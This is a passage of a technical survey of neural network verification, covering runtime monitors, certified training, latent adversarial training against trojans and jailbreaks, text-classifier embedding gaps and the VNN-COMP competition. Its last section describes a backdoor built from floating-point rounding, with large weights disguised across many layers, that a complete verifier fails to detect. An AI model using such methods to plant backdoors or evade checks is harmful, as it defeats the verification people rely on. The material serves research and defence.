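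*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reduced false alarms by using verification to build the monitor. For each training image, the method computes bounds on the late-layer values under any perturbation up to a chosen size. The monitor then accepts all values within these bounds, not just the image's own activation, so an image within the chosen distance of a training image never triggers a warning. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images, while the monitor detected unfamiliar situations, such as darkness or ice on the track, about as often as before.

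At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.125% still means an average of one false alarm every 80 seconds. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever gave a warning. If a proof relies on the monitor, widening the monitor also makes the property harder to prove, because it must then hold over a larger set of activations.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes other ways to adjust the monitor. One groups the training activations into clusters and puts a separate box around each, which leaves out the empty space between them. Another warns only when several neurons are out of range. This reduces false alarms, but it also accepts activations outside the set on which the property was proved, so the proof doesn't cover everything the monitor accepts unless the verifier searches that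 larger set too.

When a monitor warns about a legitimate image, engineers can widen the bounds and repeat the proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, did this with a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a track. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, using bounds from the training data plus a margin, and widened the bounds whenever the car's values exceeded them.

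A proof for a wider range can reuse the rest of the old proof if the values two layers later stay within the old bounds. In one example, two inputs that ranged from −1 to 1 now range up to 1.1. Simple interval arithmetic raises the upper bound on a neuron two layers later from 12 to 12.4, which is above the old bound, but an exact calculation shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2. Across four networks, proofs for the wider bounds took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original proof time.

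Much of the current research on monitoring hidden layers aims to detect errors as they happen. *TRIM* (2026) uses activation statistics to monitor 3D object detectors. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) combines conditions on learned representations into rules about behaviour over time, such as that a gripper must not drop an object before reaching the deposit box, but it describes writing formal specifications over such representations as an open challenge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) classes a warning threshold chosen by testing as empirical evidence, not a formal safety guarantee.

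### Placing an image generator before the network

Another way to get the missing image is to put an image generator in front of the network and verify the two together, as Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) do in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*. The generator takes a short description of a scene and produces the network's input image. Any counterexample is one of these descriptions, and running the generator on it gives the image.

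Their network estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. The true distance and the car's angle describe the scene. They trained the generator on 10,000 black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels from a driving simulator, then divided the range of scenes into 400 cells. For each cell, they asked whether the estimate was always within 0.25 metres of the true distance.

A second experiment added breaks in the lane marker. The generator had a third input for these breaks and learned that input's meaning from the images. The permitted error rose to 0.5 metres.

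| Experiment | Cells | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and angle | 400 | 218 | 56 | 126 |
| With breaks in the marker | 242 | 89 | 88 | 65 |

The first experiment took 208 hours, with up to five cells running at a time, although the distance network had only one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Finding a counterexample generally took less time than completing a proof.

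The results apply only to images that the generator can produce. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images scored 0.823 against the originals. The network might still make an error in a cell that was proved correct if a real image differs from all the generated ones. A counterexample might also depend on a flaw in the generated image. But each counterexample specifies a distance and an angle, so someone could set up the same scene in the simulator and run the network on the resulting picture, which isn't possible for the Audi candidates.

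### How close the generated images are to real ones

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) measured this gap for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Its inputs were the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for other variation in the images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions, and that it settles near the centre line within 16 seconds from moderate headings.

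For each training image, they then used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce. This showed that one generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. They chose another generator, but had to exclude the extreme values of its two extra inputs because these often gave images with visible flaws.

Such a test covers only the images in the sample. According to *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), a full guarantee would require every real image of every state to lie within a distance ε of some generated image of that state. A verifier could then cover the real images by allowing perturbations of up to ε around each generated one. But the paper has to assume that this condition holds, because nobody can list all the real images.

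In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) extend the method to a car that must brake before an obstacle. They join several steps of driving into one large network so that errors in the bounds do not build up at each step. They acknowledge that safety with the generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) returned to this braking problem with a stronger verification procedure and a new generator. The extra inputs of a GAN have no definite meaning, so a proof over a range of them doesn't correspond to any clear set of conditions. In the new generator, which they call a world model, each extra input is a physical quantity, such as one describing the lighting. The table covers 10,000 cells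 of starting distance and speed.

| Generator | Verification by | Time (GPU-hours) | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the last row. For that row they also used a simpler distance estimator than the original colour benchmark's estimator, which has attention layers that are harder to bound.

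The verifier settled every cell only for the greyscale GAN, the less faithful of the two generators. The GAN's images resemble the camera's rather poorly, scoring 0.449 for structural similarity, while the colour world model's scored 0.823. Even for the world model, Akinwande and colleagues measured fidelity only on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera.

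*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also describes a competition benchmark that includes an image generator. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the two distances match. A mismatch alone doesn't show which network is wrong.

For some scenes, a geometric model can replace the learned generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, compute bounds on the image directly from the system's state and prove them sound. This removes the generator's errors but requires a geometric description of the scene, and Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes.

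## Training against hidden-layer candidates that are never mapped back

Training can correct the output for a candidate activation without checking whether any input produces it, a check that verification requires. If every activation in an enclosure ends up with a correct output, the network is safe, by the same argument that verifiers use. A spurious candidate, which no input produces, is therefore still useful in training because it marks a place where that proof fails.

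The earlier network has h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and output h1 + h2, where x ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and outputs above 0.8 are wrong. No input produces the candidate (0.5, 0.5), but it lies in the enclosing box and gives an output of 1, so it blocks the proof. Suppose training reduces both outgoing weights from 1 to 0.8. The output at (0.5, 0.5) falls to 0.8, and the box is now enough to prove the network safe. But the output at x = 0.5 also falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If the network was meant to measure the distance of x from zero, training has made it less accurate in order to remove a spurious candidate.

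### COLT: one layer at a time

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, built a training method around such candidates and called it COLT, for convex layerwise adversarial training. It works through the network as follows:

1. Train the whole network on inputs perturbed by PGD.
2. Freeze the first layer's weights. For each training example, enclose that layer's reachable set in a zonotope, the shape that Koller and colleagues also used.
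3. Search the zonotope with PGD for an activation that gives the later layers a high loss, which is a measure of how wrong the output is.
4. Adjust the later layers' weights to lower the loss at that activation.
5. After many rounds, freeze the next layer too and repeat the search one layer deeper.

*Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which reuses this procedure, describes each zonotope by coordinates between −1 and 1, so an attack can stay inside the zonotope by clipping coordinates to that range. A single forward pass could check each candidate, as in Koller and colleagues' method, but COLT does not need this check.

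COLT also penalises ReLUs in the next layer that might be active or inactive, according to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022). If a neuron's incoming value ranges from a negative bound ℓ to a positive bound u, the penalty is −ℓ·u, which equals the area of the zonotope's relaxation of that ReLU. For example, a range of −0.5 to 0.5 adds 0.25, while a range of 0.1 to 1.1 adds nothing because the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation.

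Balunovic and Vechev tested COLT on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. The network classified 78.4% of the unperturbed test images correctly, and a verifier proved it robust on 60.5%. The best concurrent method reached 71.5% and 54.0%. The proofs apply to the finished network, so they hold even if the attacks during training missed the worst activations.

COLT needs a lot of computation. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that COLT takes almost two days to train a four-layer network. The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich (2020), which published the code, warns that certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take several days.

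### When the enclosure is loose

Freezing the front part also keeps the enclosure at the cut constant, so training can make the back part handle the surplus activations better but can't remove them.

Fan and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness*, found a related problem when they trained networks layer by layer. If the enclosure was loose, the attack easily found high-loss activations that lay far from the enclosure's boundary. They concluded that lowering the loss at such points does not guarantee a tighter enclosure, and neither do COLT's penalties.

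Training layer by layer against these candidates still improved certified robustness in Fan and Li's experiments, mostly in the first two layers, although their method was already competitive when it attacked only the input.

That method, AdvIBP, trains directly for tighter bounds. It combines the loss on perturbed inputs with a loss from interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a box around the reachable set layer by layer. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, AdvIBP certified 33.4% of images and COLT 27.5%, but at 2/255 AdvIBP certified 48.3% and COLT 60.5%. Fan and Li used a less precise verifier, which may explain part of the gap at 2/255, but they suspect that training on box bounds also left the network with less capacity to learn.

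### TAPS: training both parts together

Mao and colleagues' method, TAPS, removes the need to freeze the front part. For each training example, it uses IBP to compute a box around the front part's reachable set. It then runs a separate PGD attack inside the box for each incorrect class, searching for the activation that most raises that class's score relative to the correct one's. The loss combines the worst results, and training adjusts both parts of the network to lower it.

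To train the front part, TAPS needs a rule for how the candidate would move if the edges of the box moved. Mao and colleagues chose one based on the candidate's position in the box. For each neuron, a candidate at the lower edge passes its full training signal to that edge, one a quarter of the way up passes half, and one in the middle passes nothing. The upper edge works the same way. The front part can therefore learn to shrink the box where that lowers the loss, which COLT could do only indirectly, through its penalty on the next layer.

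TAPS gives up soundness during training. With IBP alone, a low enough loss proves that the network is robust around a training example. In TAPS, the box makes the loss too high and the attack, which may miss the worst activation, makes it too low. These errors partly cancel, so the loss is a good estimate of the worst-case loss. It is not a bound, though, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

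The table shows Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10. SABR runs IBP on a small box around an adversarial input instead of on the whole perturbation region. STAPS combines SABR with TAPS.

| Method | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
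| TAPS | 75.09% | 61.56% | 49.76% | 35.10% |
| STAPS | 79.76% | 62.98% | 52.82% | 34.65% |

TAPS certified many more images than COLT at 8/255, but only about one percentage point more at 2/255, where TAPS was also less accurate. Some of the difference may be due to network size, since Mao and colleagues used a seven-layer network and describe COLT as limited to relatively small networks.

Comparing SABR with STAPS is a better test of the hidden-layer attack, because STAPS adds that attack to SABR. Adding it barely changed the certified share on CIFAR-10, but raised it from 20.46% to 22.16% on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images.

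Training only on hidden-layer candidates made the network much harder to verify. Mao and colleagues normally multiply the TAPS loss by the IBP loss, which keeps the network easy to verify. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the verifier proved the resulting network robust on 93.62% of images, taking 6.9 seconds per image on average. With the TAPS loss alone, the network withstood attacks on 94.5% of images, but the verifier proved it robust on only 17.5%, at 817 seconds per image. The second result covers only the part of the test set that the verifier reached in two days, but the gap is large, and it shows that correcting the worst activations an attack can find doesn't make a network easy to verify.

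### Certified training in 2026

Recent methods get slightly better results without attacking hidden layers. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss on an adversarial input and the IBP loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on perturbed inputs and adds the IBP loss. CC-DIST, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), trains the network to imitate a teacher's hidden features. Melis and colleagues compare these methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using results from a later study that tuned TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP more carefully.

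| Method | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CC-DIST | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| Better of TAPS and STAPS | 77.05% | 64.21% |

The teacher's results show why training for proofs is still necessary. It classified 88.67% of images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41%, but α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit.

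Differences of less than a point between methods may reflect tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the best settings of IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and another older method, and found that earlier papers had often tuned them poorly. At 8/255, they found only marginal progress since IBP first appeared. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test set, which inflates results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method did worse.

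### Latent adversarial training

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use hidden-layer candidates to protect a network against failures whose triggering inputs nobody has found, rather than to prove robustness. One example is a trojan, a behaviour planted in a network through its training data and set off by a particular trigger.

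For an example x with correct answer y, the attack searches for a perturbation δ within a chosen size limit that maximises the loss of B(F(x) + δ). Training then adjusts the weights of both F and B to lower that loss. Unlike the Latent Attack, the method never searches for an input that would produce the perturbed activation.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs can't produce every hidden state, and they treat this as an advantage. Hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than inputs do, so a perturbation there might set off a harmful behaviour even if nobody knows what input triggers it. To keep the attack away from irrelevant states, they clip each neuron's activation to its range over the current batch of examples. These ranges are rough estimates from data and may exclude some states that real inputs can produce.

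They planted trojans in several networks, then trained the networks further on clean data while perturbing either the inputs or a hidden layer. They measured how well each method balanced ordinary performance against robustness.

- On ImageNet, the improvement in this balance was 68% greater with hidden-layer perturbations, both for types of attack not used in training and for trojans triggered by a patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of an image, it was 1.5% greater.
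- On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, the improvement was about 1% greater for both human-written attacks and trojans.
- On Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, hidden-layer perturbations removed trojans better with one training dataset, and input-side perturbations did so with another.

Casper and colleagues chose which hidden layer to perturb by trying several, so extra tuning may account for some of the advantage. They also found it difficult to choose the perturbation size in a principled way, and they did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a language model's safety training. In some of the Llama runs, training with either kind of perturbation made a trojan harder to remove.

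Defending against jailbreaks has since become a main use of the method. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a targeted version, in which the attack perturbs hidden values at four depths to make a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely, and training then reverses the effect. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) explains that searching for harmful prompts takes a lot of computation and never finds them all, whereas perturbing hidden values makes large-scale training practical. It drops the specific target and reports that this protects against a wider range of behaviours. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the targeted method to personality statements, training a model to keep disagreeing with undesirable ones while an attack pushes it to agree.

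### Whether unreachable activations waste capacity

A network has limited capacity, so training it on activations that no input produces may make it worse on real inputs. Mao and colleagues argue that this happens with IBP, because its boxes make a network look less robust than it is, so training uses capacity to correct errors that cannot occur. The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 fit this explanation, since IBP was about 13 percentage points less accurate than STAPS and certified fewer images.

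Mao and colleagues report that sound training with tighter enclosures gives worse results than training with boxes, even though tighter enclosures contain fewer unreachable activations. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise, so results depend on how easy an enclosure is to train on as well as on how many unreachable activations it contains.

Casper and colleagues' results also count against the objection. Their hidden-layer perturbations usually harmed performance on clean data less than input perturbations did, even though some of the perturbed states were probably unreachable. But training with hidden-layer perturbations may still lower performance compared with ordinary training. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains language models with random hidden-layer perturbations, then blends the new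 weights with the original ones to limit any loss of general ability.

Including unreachable activations is easier to justify in certified training, where a wrong output anywhere in the verifier's enclosure prevents the proof. Latent adversarial training doesn't produce a proof, so perturbing an unreachable state helps only if the correction carries over to states that real inputs produce. Casper and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar attacks suggest that it often does, but the training can also do harm, since it made some trojans harder to remove.

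## Text classifiers: perturbed embeddings that match no sentence

A text classifier usually has two parts. The front part is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector called an embedding, and the back part is a smaller network that classifies the vector. The verifier searches a continuous region of vectors, but the reachable set contains only the isolated points that sentences produce, so a vector the verifier finds may not match any sentence. This problem doesn't arise when a verifier changes the pixels of an image, because any change within the permitted range still produces an image.

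Suppose a chatbot has to recognise when someone asks whether it is a robot. Three versions of the question have the embeddings (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.8), and the classifier correctly recognises all three because it accepts any vector where v2 − v1 is above 0.2. But the smallest box around these embeddings also contains (0.4, 0.5), where the difference is only 0.1. The classifier gets this vector wrong, but none of the three sentences produces it, and perhaps no sentence does. A much smaller box around (0.2, 0.5) would be easy to verify, but it might not contain the embedding of any other sentence.

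In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this mismatch the embedding gap. They also use the term for cases where the embedding model places a sentence with a different meaning inside the region.

### Building regions from edited sentences

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, and for half of them the chatbot should disclose that it isn't human. The Medical dataset has 2,917 queries, of which 1,417 are medical. The classifier should recognise the medical queries so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Each embedding had 30 numbers, and the classifier had one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

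The simplest regions are cubes, in which each number in a sentence's embedding can change by up to ε. These ignore meaning. Casadio and colleagues also built regions from edited sentences:

1. Make several variants of a sentence by changing characters ("Are you a robt?"), changing words, or rephrasing it with a language model.
2. Compute the embeddings of the original and its variants.
3. Rotate the coordinates to follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most, then draw the smallest box around them.

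Rotating the box would help in the example above. If its sides ran diagonally, one pair would limit v2 − v1 to between 0.3 and 0.4. The box would still contain all three sentences but not the misclassified corner, so the proof would succeed.

### Regions proved and sentences covered

Casadio and colleagues measured the gap by comparing the share of regions that a verifier could verify with the share of newly generated variants whose embeddings fell inside the regions. They generated 144,500 variants for R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 for Medical. Their verifiers included ERAN, which propagates enclosures and is incomplete, and Marabou, which is complete.

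| Dataset | Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Boxes from word edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Boxes from rephrasings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

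The smallest cubes were easy to prove but contained almost no variants, just 10 of 11,209 on Medical. On R-U-A-Robot, boxes built from edited sentences contained a larger share of the variants than the larger cubes did, and the verifiers proved more of the boxes. On Medical, the boxes and the larger cubes contained about the same share, but the verifiers proved far more of the boxes.

The last column counts every region, including those the verifiers could not prove, so the share of new variants covered by a proof is lower than the table shows. For example, a single large box around the R-U-A-Robot questions contained 50.91% of the variants, but ERAN could not prove it.

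Training the classifier against PGD attacks inside the boxes raised the share of boxes Marabou could verify from 11.69% to 45.12% for the word edits and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the medical rephrasings. Adding the rephrasings to the training data without an attack lowered the medical share to 38.22%.

A second experiment counted only the sentences in proved regions, using up to 16 variants of each sentence. In the best results, Marabou proved 21.89% of the R-U-A-Robot regions, which contained 21.65% of the variants, and 73.47% of the Medical regions, which contained 70.6%. But Casadio and colleagues apparently built the regions from the same variants they counted. Each region contains most of its own variants by construction, so the two percentages would be similar anyway, and the result is weak evidence about new sentences.

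They also looked for sentences from the wrong class inside proved regions, and found some in at most 3 of the 3,400 R-U-A-Robot regions and in none of the Medical ones. One was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which lay in a region meant for questions about being a robot, so the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it. Here, the chatbot would only disclose unnecessarily that it isn't human, but if a dangerous message lay in a region meant only for safe ones, the proof could guarantee that it gets through.

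Some rephrasings had also changed the meaning before anyone drew a box. Two people checked a sample of the R-U-A-Robot rephrasings. One judged that 78% kept the correct label, and the other judged that 70% did.

### What a safenlp counterexample shows

The safenlp benchmark uses this method. It consists of 1,080 randomly selected boxes, each paired with one of two classifiers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. To check a counterexample, the organisers confirm that the vector is in the box and run the classifier on it. They don't run the embedding model or ask for a sentence.

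Koller and colleagues found counterexamples for 621 of these boxes, so the classifier is wrong somewhere in each one and no verifier can prove those boxes safe. For the whole system, these counterexamples are only candidates, because they may not match any message that someone could type. The proofs do carry over to text, because any sentence whose embedding lies in a proved box gets the guaranteed class.

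A simple first check is to run the classifier on the sentences used to build the box. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Red-Teaming* with three toxic-text classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the last hidden state for each of 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around these states. Only one linear layer and a sigmoid came after the last hidden state, so they could directly calculate which corner of a box had the lowest score. In every configuration, that score was below the toxicity threshold.

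Kezins and colleagues consider it impossible to turn such a point back into text. But when they ran the classifiers on the original texts, some texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the thresholds of 0.13 to 0.80. These are real failures, and they make the search redundant for the single box around all 10,000 texts, because a box that contains a misclassified text cannot be proved safe.

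### Getting from a vector back to text

The vector that a verifier returns is almost certain to be spurious, because sentences produce only isolated points. A more useful check is whether any sentence has an embedding in the misclassified part of the region. In the robot example, that part is a triangle with corners (0.3, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). Even if no sentence produces the candidate (0.4, 0.5), a sentence with the embedding (0.38, 0.52) would be a real counterexample.

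One way to look for such a sentence is to compare the candidate with the embeddings of known sentences or tokens and take the nearest one. This always returns a result, but the result may be the original text, as Mishra and colleagues found with steered activations.

Another way is to search over paraphrases. If the search checks every paraphrase on a finite list fixed in advance and finds no counterexample, this proves that the list contains none. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses this approach to certify that a comparison between two texts is stable. The user declares a finite set of edits, such as synonyms and harmless typing errors, and the certificate covers only those edits.

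A list of a sentence's possible misspellings soon becomes long. With an alphabet of 30 characters, about 2,400 texts are one edit (an insertion, deletion or replacement) away from a 40-character sentence, and nearly three million are two edits away. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) avoids listing them by bounding how much each edit can change the output of a convolutional classifier. For example, if the margin is 0.5 and one edit can lower it by at most 0.2, two edits cannot change the class. This guarantee applies directly to text, so it has no embedding gap.

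A third way is to train a decoder, a network that generates a sentence from a given vector. It produces text even when no sentence matches the vector, so someone still has to run the whole system on that text.

| Method | What a failed search proves |
|---|---|
| Nearest known sentence or token | Nothing about other texts |
| Paraphrases generated as needed | Nothing about other texts |
| Every text in a declared list | No text in the list works |
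| Trained decoder | Nothing |
| Every text up to a length limit | No text within that limit works |

Only the last method can rule out every sentence up to a given length, and it is rarely practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 texts of ten tokens.

### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

An exhaustive search becomes practical for some language models if the hidden states at every position are known. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost certainly produce different hidden states, a property called injectivity. Their SipIt algorithm uses this property to recover a prompt one token at a time.

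Injectivity means that a hidden state comes from at most one prompt, but a perturbed state may come from none. When a prompt does exist, the main benefit of injectivity is a faster search. SipIt can move on as soon as it finds a matching token, whereas an earlier method without this guarantee had to score the whole vocabulary first, according to Nikolaou and colleagues.

To prove that no prompt exists, SipIt has to try every token at the position where it fails. If it fails at the first position, the proof holds even without injectivity. At later positions the proof needs injectivity, because otherwise a different prefix might match the earlier states and the remaining ones too.

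The theorem assumes exact real numbers and smooth activation functions, among other conditions. Słowikowski and Majewski state that GPT-2 meets them all. Computers round numbers, so a search has to accept small mismatches. If the tolerance is loose, several tokens may fit at one position, and the search has to follow each of them. If every branch fails, no prompt of that length comes within the tolerance at every position. A search like this could also test a whole region of hidden states, but in the worst case it would have to try every possible text.

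Kezins and colleagues' boxes restrict only the state at the last position, so SipIt cannot use them to reject a wrong first token. If a real prompt produced a state in the GPT-2 classifier, injectivity implies that no other prompt produces the same state. Finding that prompt from the state alone could still require trying a huge number of texts, and probably no prompt exactly produces an artificial point at the corner of a box.

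### When every hidden state has an input

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that many building blocks of modern networks are almost always surjective, including those that use pre-layer normalisation. Such a block computes x + f(x), where f normalises x before doing anything else, which keeps the size of f(x) below some limit M.

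To produce a target y, the block needs an input x with x + f(x) = y, or x = y − f(x). The function that maps x to y − f(x) is continuous, and its values are all within M of y, so it maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one point in that ball unchanged, and that point is an input that produces y. A stack of such blocks is also surjective, because we can find an input for each block in turn, starting from the last.

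Every perturbed hidden state between these blocks, including those used in latent adversarial training, can therefore be produced by some list of input vectors, provided someone can feed vectors directly into the model. Someone who can only type text can produce almost none of these states exactly. This is consistent with Mishra and colleagues, who allowed only real tokens as input and proved that almost certainly no prompt produces a given steered activation. Surjectivity also doesn't guarantee that the input lies in a particular perturbation region, so it cannot settle a robustness query.

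Jiang and Haghtalab use surjectivity to study jailbreaks. If a model is surjective, every output, including harmful ones, has an input that produces it, and an attacker with enough information and computing power could find that input. But a model that isn't surjective is not necessarily safe, because the outputs it cannot produce may all be harmless.

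## Whether the returned input still fails on the deployed network

When a verifier returns an input as a counterexample, someone still has to confirm that the input lies in the perturbation region and that the deployed network gives a wrong output for it. The first check compares each coordinate with its limits, and the second takes one forward pass. An input found on a merged or relaxed network can fail because that network's outputs can differ from the deployed network's. Rounding errors can also make it fail.

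A solver that lets each equation be off by up to a millionth can return an input that doesn't fail on the real network. For example, if a network has h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and output h1 + h2, and outputs above 0.8 are wrong, the solver could return x = 0.8 with h1 = 0.8000005. The real network outputs 0.8, which is allowed. Rounding can also push an input out of the allowed region. If x may be at most 0.1, a 32-bit floating-point number stores that limit as about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. Counterexamples often lie at the edge of the region, so this matters in practice.

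### How the competition checks counterexamples

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, uses this check to settle disagreements. Nobody knows the right answer to most of its queries in advance, so a tool that reports a counterexample has to supply one that works. Kaulen and colleagues report that under the 2025 rules, a correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and no answer scored zero.

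Tools were supposed to submit the network's output with each input, but some outputs were missing or differed from what the organisers computed. The organisers ignored all the submitted outputs and ran the inputs themselves with onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. They then found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of 0.000001. The table covers the main track, where the maximum score was 1,600. Its "wrong" columns include missing counterexamples.

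| Tool | Score, no tolerance | Wrong | Score, small tolerance | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

Every tool got credit for the same number of counterexamples under both scorings. The tolerance changed only how many proofs counted as wrong. Apparently, when a counterexample failed the strict check, the tool that found it lost no points, but the counterexample no longer counted against tools that claimed a proof. On one benchmark where every instance has a counterexample, α,β-CROWN got credit under the strict scoring for finding all 50, and CORA got credit for proving that 18 of the same instances had none. With the tolerance, CORA's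 score on that benchmark fell from 180 to −2,700.

The lenient scoring is therefore the better guide to which proofs were wrong. Under it, NNV fell from first to last place on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, because 19 of its 190 proofs there no longer counted. NNV has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain those errors. SobolBox samples inputs and comes with no claim that its proofs are sound. Of its 437 wrong answers, 403 were on safenlp.

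A tolerance can also accept an input that the network handles correctly. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that hold on different hardware, which would avoid this problem. Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the next competition would be in Lisbon in July 2026.

### A backdoor that a complete verifier missed

Rounding can also make a verifier miss a real counterexample. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 significant digits, so 10^17 + 1 rounds to 10^17, and subtracting 10^17 leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents networks built around a neuron that computes this sum.

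Zombori and colleagues targeted MIPVerify, which turns a query into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. The network's creator can make the deployed network add the 1 last and get 1, but the solver behind MIPVerify determines its own order. They tried 8,500 settings of a small network with each of three solvers. A counterexample existed every time, but MIPVerify always reported none.

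They then added the neuron to an MNIST network from Wong and Kolter as a backdoor. If the top-left pixel is above 0.05, the network changes its answer to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, and an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 could cause an error on every image. MIPVerify reported that errors were possible on 4.38% of images, the same as without the backdoor. One forward pass with the pixel changed would have exposed the fault, but the tester would have needed to know which pixel to change.

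Weights of 10^17 are easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues replaced each one with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer in nearly every test.

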